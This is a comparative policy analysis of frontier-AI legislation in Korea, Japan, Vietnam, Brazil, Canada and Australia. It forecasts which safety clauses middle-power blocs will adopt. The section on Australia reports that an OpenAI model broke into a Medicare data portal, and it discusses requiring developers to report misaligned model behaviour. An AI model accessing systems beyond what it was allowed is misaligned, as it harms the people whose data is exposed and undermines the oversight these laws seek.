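The bill borrows the EU's term "systemic risk" but changes its meaning. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, quotes the bill's definition, which covers possible harmful effects from a "general-purpose and generative" AI system that significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights. The EU's definition also names public health, safety and public security. Brazil's constitution protects life and security as rights, so a court might read the bill as covering those harms too, but a developer would have more room to argue that a cyberattack on a power grid falls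 outside the definition.

The Senate didn't adopt a compute threshold. In the English version from the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), the developer of a general-purpose model makes a preliminary assessment of the model's risks, including systemic ones. If it finds systemic risk, then before selling access to the model it must document its tests, manage foreseeable risks and record those it can't remove. Companies must also report serious incidents involving any kind of AI.

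The bill therefore keeps much of Article 55 but, at least initially, lets developers decide whether those obligations apply to them. A threshold would be cruder but much harder to evade.

The bill would cap fines at R$50 million (roughly $9 million) per violation, and a company's fine also could not exceed 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. A very large developer would therefore face a fixed ceiling, as under Kenya's data-protection law, though Brazil's would be far higher.

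Brazil's drafting process is the best documented of the four. The Senate committee's minutes, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), list 149 amendments by 28 November 2024. An earlier attempt to vote on the committee's report had failed. Brasil de Fato attributed the failure to lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation, and to resistance from the right.

The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, then produced a softer text. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, the new text moved away from stricter obligations for high-risk AI after businesses, artists and unions had all mobilised. This is much better evidence of why a clause weakened than anything in the African data-protection laws. Data Privacy Brasil campaigns for digital rights and Brasil de Fato is a left-wing outlet, so both may be quick to blame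 industry, but the sequence of events supports their account.

It is less clear that lobbyists cared about systemic risk. The evidence concerns duties for high-risk uses, which would affect Brazilian banks, employers and retailers, while the frontier clauses would mainly affect a few foreign companies.

The Chamber of Deputies has since discussed the bill many times without passing a text. Its special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026), the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. In late August, during an election campaign, Ribeiro was still in charge of the bill (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo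 defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

The proposed regulator raises a constitutional problem because only Brazil's executive can propose new administrative structures, and the Senate's bill came from a senator. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that the government sent a complementary bill in December 2025 to create the supervisory system, and that Congress must combine it with the main bill. If the Chamber makes significant changes, the whole text goes back to the Senate.

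### Canada's lapsed bill and Australia's plan

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, is older than the four texts above. It dates from June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and mitigate risks and to tell a minister about material harm. The government proposed extra duties for general-purpose systems in 2023, but Bill C-27 lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

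Some of the Canadian bill's ideas may have survived in Korea. According to an analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, the Korean Act has articles similar to those in both Canada's bill and the EU's AI Act, including the definition of high-impact AI and the rules on safety and reporting. The resemblance doesn't prove copying. But Canada's bill was still pending when Korea passed its Act, and it died 11 days later without being enacted, so a search limited to enacted laws would miss a possible source of the Korean Act.

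Australia had also given up on a broad AI law. The government consulted for two and a half years on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and then dropped them "with almost no explanation", according to Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* set out a plan to rely instead on existing regulators, with advice from a new AI safety institute.

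The Australian government changed its mind in 2026. In a July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory standards for AI. Two months later, OpenAI told the government that in June one of its models had broken into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system.

On 10 November Albanese announced duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls at every stage of development and deployment, and rapid notification of incidents. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and ongoing disclosure of safety frameworks.

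These are mostly the same clauses as in the EU's Code and the Illinois law, despite the remark about borrowing. The Medicare breach probably explains why incident reporting is so prominent, but it can't explain the whole change of policy, because Albanese had promised mandatory standards before the government knew about the breach.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One is to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. That could go further than most incident clauses, which apply only when serious harm has happened or seems likely. Another recommendation is to apply criminal penalties to the worst violations.

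Plans are easy to weaken, and Australia has already abandoned one. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported in July that a bill on the earlier standards should reach parliament in early 2027. 김 notes that the government has yet to decide which models the frontier duties will cover and when those duties will start.

### The countries compared

The table codes each text against the template it most resembles. "None" means that neither the text nor its template has such a clause. Canada's bill is older than the frontier templates, so its column gives the contents without a code. Australia's column shows only what the government has promised.

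| | Korea | Japan | Vietnam | Brazil | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and date | Act, December 2024; decree, January 2026 | Act, May 2025 | Act, December 2025 | Senate bill, December 2024 | Bill, June 2022 | Plan, November 2026 |
| Status | In force | In force | In force | Before the Chamber | Lapsed | Announced |
| Closest template | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty | EU AI Act | EU AI Act | Not applicable | EU Code of Practice |
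| Frontier models as a category | Weakened: higher threshold and two more conditions | None | Dropped | Weakened: no threshold | Not in the original bill | Promised, not yet defined |
| Assessing and mitigating risk | Kept | Weakened: guidance only | Weakened: depends on the use | Weakened: developer decides if systemic risk exists | For high-impact systems | Promised |
| Incident reporting | Weakened: monitor and respond | None | Kept, for AI in general | Kept, for AI in general | Material harm | Promised |
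| Security of model weights | Dropped | None | Dropped | Dropped | No specific rule | Promised, as security controls |
| Outside testing of frontier models | None | Added: state institute, without compulsion | None | None | Minister could order an audit | Promised |
| Regulator | Science ministry | None | Science ministry | Depends on a second bill | Minister | New body |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won | None | Left to government rules | R$50 million, with a 2% limit for companies | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, if higher | Undecided |

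Korea, Vietnam and Brazil left out a specific duty to protect model weights. Few developers in Vietnam or Brazil have weights that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal, so drafters there may have seen no need for the duty. That explanation doesn't apply to Korea, which is trying to build frontier models.

Incident reporting did better, perhaps because it is useful even to a country with no developers of its own. Australia learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened, and only because OpenAI chose to report it. A government in that position has an obvious reason to want a law requiring developers to report incidents, wherever they are based.

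### Laws that nobody has tested

Korea's grace period runs until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Until it ends, a lack of reported violations could mean that companies are complying or that the ministry isn't checking.

In November 2026, ten months after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported complaints that it was still unclear which company bears which duty. Critics also said the law has too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

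Vietnam's rules have had even less time to work. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025). The first deadline is in March 2027 and the last is in September 2027. Many details also depend on further government rules.

Japan's power to name companies will be hard to judge even after several years, because rare use could mean either that companies are behaving well to avoid embarrassment or that officials are reluctant to embarrass them.

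Article 32 of Korea's law is supposed to make developers find and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt. But during the grace period, the ministry will generally investigate only after someone has been hurt, under an exception for serious harm. The first enforcement case could therefore show how Korea responds to a disaster, but not whether Article 32 can prevent one.

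## What the record predicts for middle-power blocs

Hardly any government has enforced a frontier-AI law yet, so a forecast of which safety clauses will spread has to rely heavily on the data-protection record. This comparison is reasonable only where clauses in the two fields serve similar purposes. Four data-protection clauses have fairly close counterparts in frontier AI, though each pair differs in ways that affect the forecast.

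### Matching the clauses

Like an impact assessment, a frontier developer's risk assessment makes an organisation work out what could go wrong before it acts. But a hospital that assesses a new patient database knows what the database is for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model can't know everything its customers will do with it. A careless risk assessment could also endanger people who have never used the model, while a careless impact assessment mostly endangers the people in one set of files.

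AI incident reports are the counterpart of breach notices in data-protection law. In both cases the company may be the only one that knows what happened, and Chatham House (2026) notes that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. But AI incidents are less clear-cut than breaches because identifying one often requires a judgement about cause. If a criminal uses a model to attack a water company, the water company sees the attack and the developer has the record of the conversation. Neither can easily connect the two, so if only the developer has a duty to report, some incidents will go unreported.

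An AI regulator is the counterpart of a data-protection authority, but it needs different staff. At a data-protection authority, a few lawyers can read a local company's policies and order it to change them. An AI regulator in Nairobi would need people who can test a frontier model, and the cooperation of a company in San Francisco. The two also need independence for different reasons. Data-protection authorities need it mainly because governments hold so much personal data. Few governments build frontier models, so an AI regulator needs it more to resist pressure from ministers who are courting the developers' investment.

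The weakest match is between accountability records and safety frameworks. Under the GDPR, organisations keep records to prove they follow rules written by legislators. Developers write the rules in their own safety frameworks, so a framework is more like a CBPR certificate, a voluntary promise that a regulator may be able to enforce. A country can therefore keep the framework clause intact and still have no influence over the standard developers set for themselves.

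### Where the analogy breaks down

Most middle powers have few or no frontier developers to regulate. South Korea's science ministry counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Without local developers, a legislature faces less of the lobbying that weakened the American bills, so strict clauses should be easier to pass, but they will be harder to enforce. Kenya could fine Oppo because Oppo sells phones there, but a frontier developer may have no office, staff or assets in a country where millions of people use its model.

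Countries that pass strict AI laws also get no reward comparable to an EU adequacy decision, and they may face a penalty. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that the US Embassy responded to a British ban with a warning about burdens on American firms. President Trump has issued an executive order against "overseas extortion" of US technology companies.

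Downloadable models pose a problem that data protection never really had. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models with open weights cost very little to obtain. A firm in Jakarta can run one on its own servers without a contract with the developer, and can train away its refusals. A regulator might fine the developer, if the developer has assets in Indonesia, but it can't recall the copies. Data-protection law avoids this problem because its duties fall on whoever uses the data. AI law could do the same by regulating whoever runs a large model, but it would then cover many more organisations, most of them local and some small.

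The United States can also withhold models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer. DW reports that the government lifted the controls about three weeks later and had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

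A middle power's best threat is an order to stop operating, which can hurt a company far more than a fine, as Côte d'Ivoire showed with the Yango app. But a government that already worries about losing access to frontier models will hesitate to ban one, since the ban would also cut off its own hospitals and banks.

Finally, severe harm may cross borders however good the local law is. In 2017, malware spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cites the case and concludes that middle powers "cannot pre-emptively regulate themselves out of an AI cyber crisis". A country could keep every clause of a good template and still be badly exposed to models that other countries regulate poorly.

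Together, these differences should make clauses easier to copy and harder to enforce. The predictions below are therefore about what laws will contain, which is also what the data-protection counts measured.

### Predictions, clause by clause

The predictions cover the first ten laws passed after December 2026 in which middle powers outside the EU set duties for frontier models. Each prediction applies only if the drafters had a template that contained the clause in question. The percentages are judgements rather than calculations.

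| Clause | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Nearly all laws have it, with varying deadlines and triggers | 85% | Fewer than eight laws require reports |
| Risk assessment | Most have it, but developers decide how much risk is acceptable | 75% | Fewer than seven have the duty, or four or more let a regulator set the level |
| AI regulator | Nearly all name one, but few make it independent | 80% | Fewer than nine name one, or four or more protect it from dismissal and instructions |
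| Safety framework | A majority require one | 65% | Fewer than six do |
| Outside evaluation | A minority make it compulsory | 60% | Five or more do |
| Security of model weights | A minority require it explicitly | 55% | Five or more do |
| Shutdown capability | Very few require it | 65% | Three or more do |
| Large fines | Most maximum fines are trivial for the biggest developers | 70% | Five or more allow fines above 1% of worldwide turnover |
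| State exemption | Nearly all exempt defence or national security | 90% | Fewer than nine do |

The case for expecting a provision to survive in national law is strongest for incident reporting. Its counterpart in data protection, breach notification, spread further than that field's other new reporting and assessment duties, and a government can use incident reports even if it has no developers of its own. Narrow definitions could still make the clause nearly useless. Three US states, for example, excluded the theft of model weights unless someone is hurt.

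Few of the data laws in Greenleaf's 2018 count required impact assessments, but all nine frontier-AI frameworks that CSIS compared include risk assessment. The AI evidence deserves more weight because a data-protection duty falls on thousands of local firms, while a frontier duty falls on a handful of companies that mostly do such assessments already. These companies also write safety frameworks for California and the EU, so giving another country a copy would add little work. It is less certain that a clause requiring these frameworks would survive, because its data-protection counterpart was the rarest provision in Greenleaf's table and Japan has legislated on AI without such a clause.

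The prediction about regulators is based on the most consistent finding in data protection, which is that countries create an authority and then limit it. The frontier AI templates give drafters even less reason to make a regulator independent, since the EU's own AI Office is part of the Commission. Australia's promised regulator is the most likely early exception.

A requirement for outside evaluation has close to even odds of surviving. California and New York dropped it, and Illinois kept it. But opposition may be fading. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary commitments that six American companies signed in September. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that already pays an auditor at home has less reason to oppose the same requirement in Australia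 or South Korea.

The forecast on weight security is even less certain. Korea, Vietnam and Brazil all left it out, but governments may add it if foreign developers start running frontier models in local data centres. The forecast on fines reflects the low caps on fines in Kenya and Korea and the risk of American retaliation. State exemptions are the easiest to predict, since even the Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes defence.

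### The blocs and proposals

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the newest text that a middle-power bloc could build on. Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States took part in the discussions but did not sign, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

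Even this short text exists in more than one version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. This is probably an earlier list, because the page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The Canadian version also lists a tenth company, Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. It omits "verification" from the urgent priorities, although the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include it.

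The verbs show which clauses the signatories took most seriously:

- Developers "commit" to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Developers also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.
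- On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements.
- On the removal of safeguards from downloadable models, developers "acknowledge the risk".

This is almost the reverse of the American laws, which kept incident reporting and dropped shutdown requirements. A shutdown promise probably requires little extra work from a company that can already switch off its own servers, provided no regulator checks how quickly it could do so.

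The French group CeSIA complains that November's Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call has no deadlines, compute threshold or penalties. It is also weaker than a September statement in which leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies signed the Paris Call, and the weaker wording on testing may have been needed to get them to sign.

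Some experts want Canada to lead a more formal coalition. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 where participants argued for a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One adviser said a coalition was needed because "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition under American leadership, and Carney reportedly agreed that the US could lead one. Canada's AI bill lapsed in 2025, so for now Canada would be asking other countries to pass clauses that its own parliament has not passed.

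The AI-safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose a far more drastic measure, a treaty to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties for dangerous research would then rise from sanctions to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence.

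The data-protection record offers little support for this. EU transfer rules also put pressure on outsiders, but a country that ignored them faced extra paperwork for its companies, not an embargo. A member of the proposed coalition would suffer heavy losses from the start, and Washington could offer it a better deal to leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty with similar aims, led by the US and China, but acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

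A future ASEAN text on frontier models will very likely be optional, with generous exemptions, because ASEAN's privacy framework and AI guides are all voluntary and its members' laws already differ widely. ASEAN's model contracts for data transfers may be a better precedent. ASEAN could write standard terms for companies and ministries that buy access to frontier models, requiring the developer to report incidents and share test results. Buyers could use these terms without waiting for ten or more parliaments to pass laws, though a small buyer would have trouble getting a large developer to sign.

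Any bloc that includes Japan or South Korea must also consider Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that both countries and the EU have joined. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter telling governments that they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. China's new AI cooperation organisation was the likely target, but the wording could also cover a middle-power safety bloc.

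### Does middle-power law move American developers?

The Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that it mostly doesn't, and that trying is becoming harmful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't build a separate model for every market, so a strict condition for selling a model abroad is in practice a rule about how to develop it.
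2. A developer that finds such a rule too costly will ask the US government for help, and middle powers have good reason to fear retaliation.
3. Using a consumer market to change foreign companies works best the first time, while few politicians are paying attention. The GDPR had that advantage, but AI law doesn't.
4. Continued attempts make AI safety look like foreign interference to Americans, and make its advocates at home look indifferent to their own country's interests.

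He would have advocates work instead on defences against misuse, on protecting middle powers' economies, and on access to frontier models.

Brookings offers a partial reply, arguing that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. It also warns that regulation without any technical capability of one's own is only "dependence management", which is close to Leicht's view.

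Leicht also doubts that the EU's Code of Practice adds enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort. The written requirements differ substantially, since SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's duties on outside evaluation, mitigation and stolen weights. His point about enforcement is stronger. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, but signing carried little risk while the Commission could not fine anyone. If the Commission orders one of them to delay a profitable model and the company complies, the second step of his argument will look much weaker.

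Another objection is that he separates national interest from global safety too sharply. Oladimeji, writing from a Nigerian perspective, argues that a policymaker who understands how AI can be misused will protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. Australia's plan for rapid incident notification, announced after the Medicare breach, supports this argument because it is frontier AI regulation in the national interest.

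Leicht is probably right about clauses that would force developers to change or delay a model, but he is less persuasive about clauses that require them to give a government information they already have. Providing incident reports and copies of safety frameworks is a small burden on developers and gives Washington little reason to retaliate. These documents would also help with the defences against misuse that he recommends.

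### Design choices for a bloc

The evidence for an entry test is stronger than for most other mechanisms. Japan created its data-protection authority partly to qualify for EU adequacy, whereas the 1981 version of Convention 108 had no such test and seems to have changed few laws outside Europe. But Mexico joined the convention and later abolished its data-protection authority, so testing members only on entry is not enough. A bloc would need to repeat the test and be able to suspend a member that fails. Examiners should also check whether the regulator has a head, a budget and staff, since several countries passed good statutes and then left the regulator's posts empty.

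A ban on reservations has limited effect because a government that wants a weaker clause rarely needs a formal reservation. It can change a definition, raise a threshold or put a ministry in charge, and nobody abroad may notice. The ban is still worth including because it has no drawbacks, but someone has to read the national statutes to find these changes.

The case for a shared evaluator comes mostly from the differences between data protection and AI. Few middle powers can staff a good testing laboratory, but a bloc could probably afford one. Governments already have a network for comparing evaluation methods, which includes the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan, though Chatham House notes that the network was not designed for political action. A single evaluator could also offer developers one test instead of ten.

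A bloc's shared evaluator would have most difficulty getting access to the models. Anthropic initially gave 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute also got access and published an evaluation, but most governments got none. An evaluator serving a large market would have a stronger claim to access than any one small country, provided its security was good enough to protect the model. But if it became too close to the developers, its poor oversight would affect every member.

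A bloc's most powerful option could be to tie market access to named clauses. The EU judged Japan's data protection as a whole and did not require it to add impact assessments, so a bloc that wants a particular clause should name it. The bloc would also need to offer something in return. Brookings recommends binding, reciprocal public procurement to build up middle-power industry, and a bloc could adapt this by buying only models that its evaluator has tested. Members could also accept one another's evaluations, but only from countries that have kept the named clauses.

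Something like an adequacy decision may be emerging from the American side. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on AI, that middle powers should build data centres for American developers in return for access to commercial models on the same terms as US customers. For restricted models such as Mythos, he expects these countries would also have to meet a shared security standard, probably set by Washington. Forethought, a research group, likewise wants middle powers to insist on equal commercial terms.

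Such deals would reward strict rules on cybersecurity and ties to China, not independent regulators or risk assessments. They also can't guarantee supply. Leicht concedes in a separate essay on importing AI that no contract entirely removes the risk of a complete cut-off, and suggests keeping a less capable model from a trusted ally as a fallback.

The largest developers are still in the United States and China, so even a well-designed bloc would leave a lot to those two governments. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, and thinks it will need the support of both.

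### Five clauses in three legislatures

Suppose three countries, Arden, Belmar and Corvia, sign an agreement with five clauses. Arden is rich and has its own frontier developers. Belmar has no frontier developers, and its security ministry dominates technology policy. Corvia is a lower-income democracy with a small civil service, and its drafters copy most of the agreement's text.

| Clause in the agreement | Arden | Belmar | Corvia |
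|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP reduce severe risks to a level the regulator accepts | Weakened: 10^26 FLOP, and the developer sets the level | Kept | Kept |
| Developers of any general-purpose model report serious incidents within 72 hours | Kept | Kept, with an added duty to report content that threatens public order | Kept |
| An outside body tests each model above 10^25 FLOP before release | Dropped: developers only disclose any outside tests | Kept: the security ministry's laboratory does it | Weakened: only "where a qualified evaluator is available" |
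| An independent regulator can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Weakened: science ministry, $1 million limit | Weakened: security ministry, 3% limit | Weakened: 3% or $50,000, whichever is lower |
| The duties also apply to models built for the state | Weakened: defence excluded | Dropped | Kept |

The five clauses could have survived in 15 cases. They survived in some form in 13 (87%), but intact in only seven (47%). Every country kept the regulator clause in altered form.

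Suppose a developer with $20 billion in turnover releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and does nothing about its risks. Arden's risk clause doesn't apply, because the model is below the higher threshold. In Belmar the developer could face a fine of $600 million, though it might stay out of the country to avoid handing its model to a security ministry. In Corvia it has clearly broken the law, but the maximum penalty is $50,000.

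A ban on reservations would change nothing, because none of the three governments made a reservation. An entry test would catch nearly every change, but Arden might then refuse to join, and the bloc would lose its only member with frontier developers. A shared evaluator would solve Corvia's shortage of specialists. If the members also bought only tested models for public use, Arden's developers would have a reason to accept testing.

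With those two changes, the testing clause could survive intact in all three countries, raising the total from seven to nine out of 15. The regulator clause would still be weakened everywhere, because ministries would be in charge in Arden and Belmar, and Corvia's independent regulator could fine a developer no more than $50,000.
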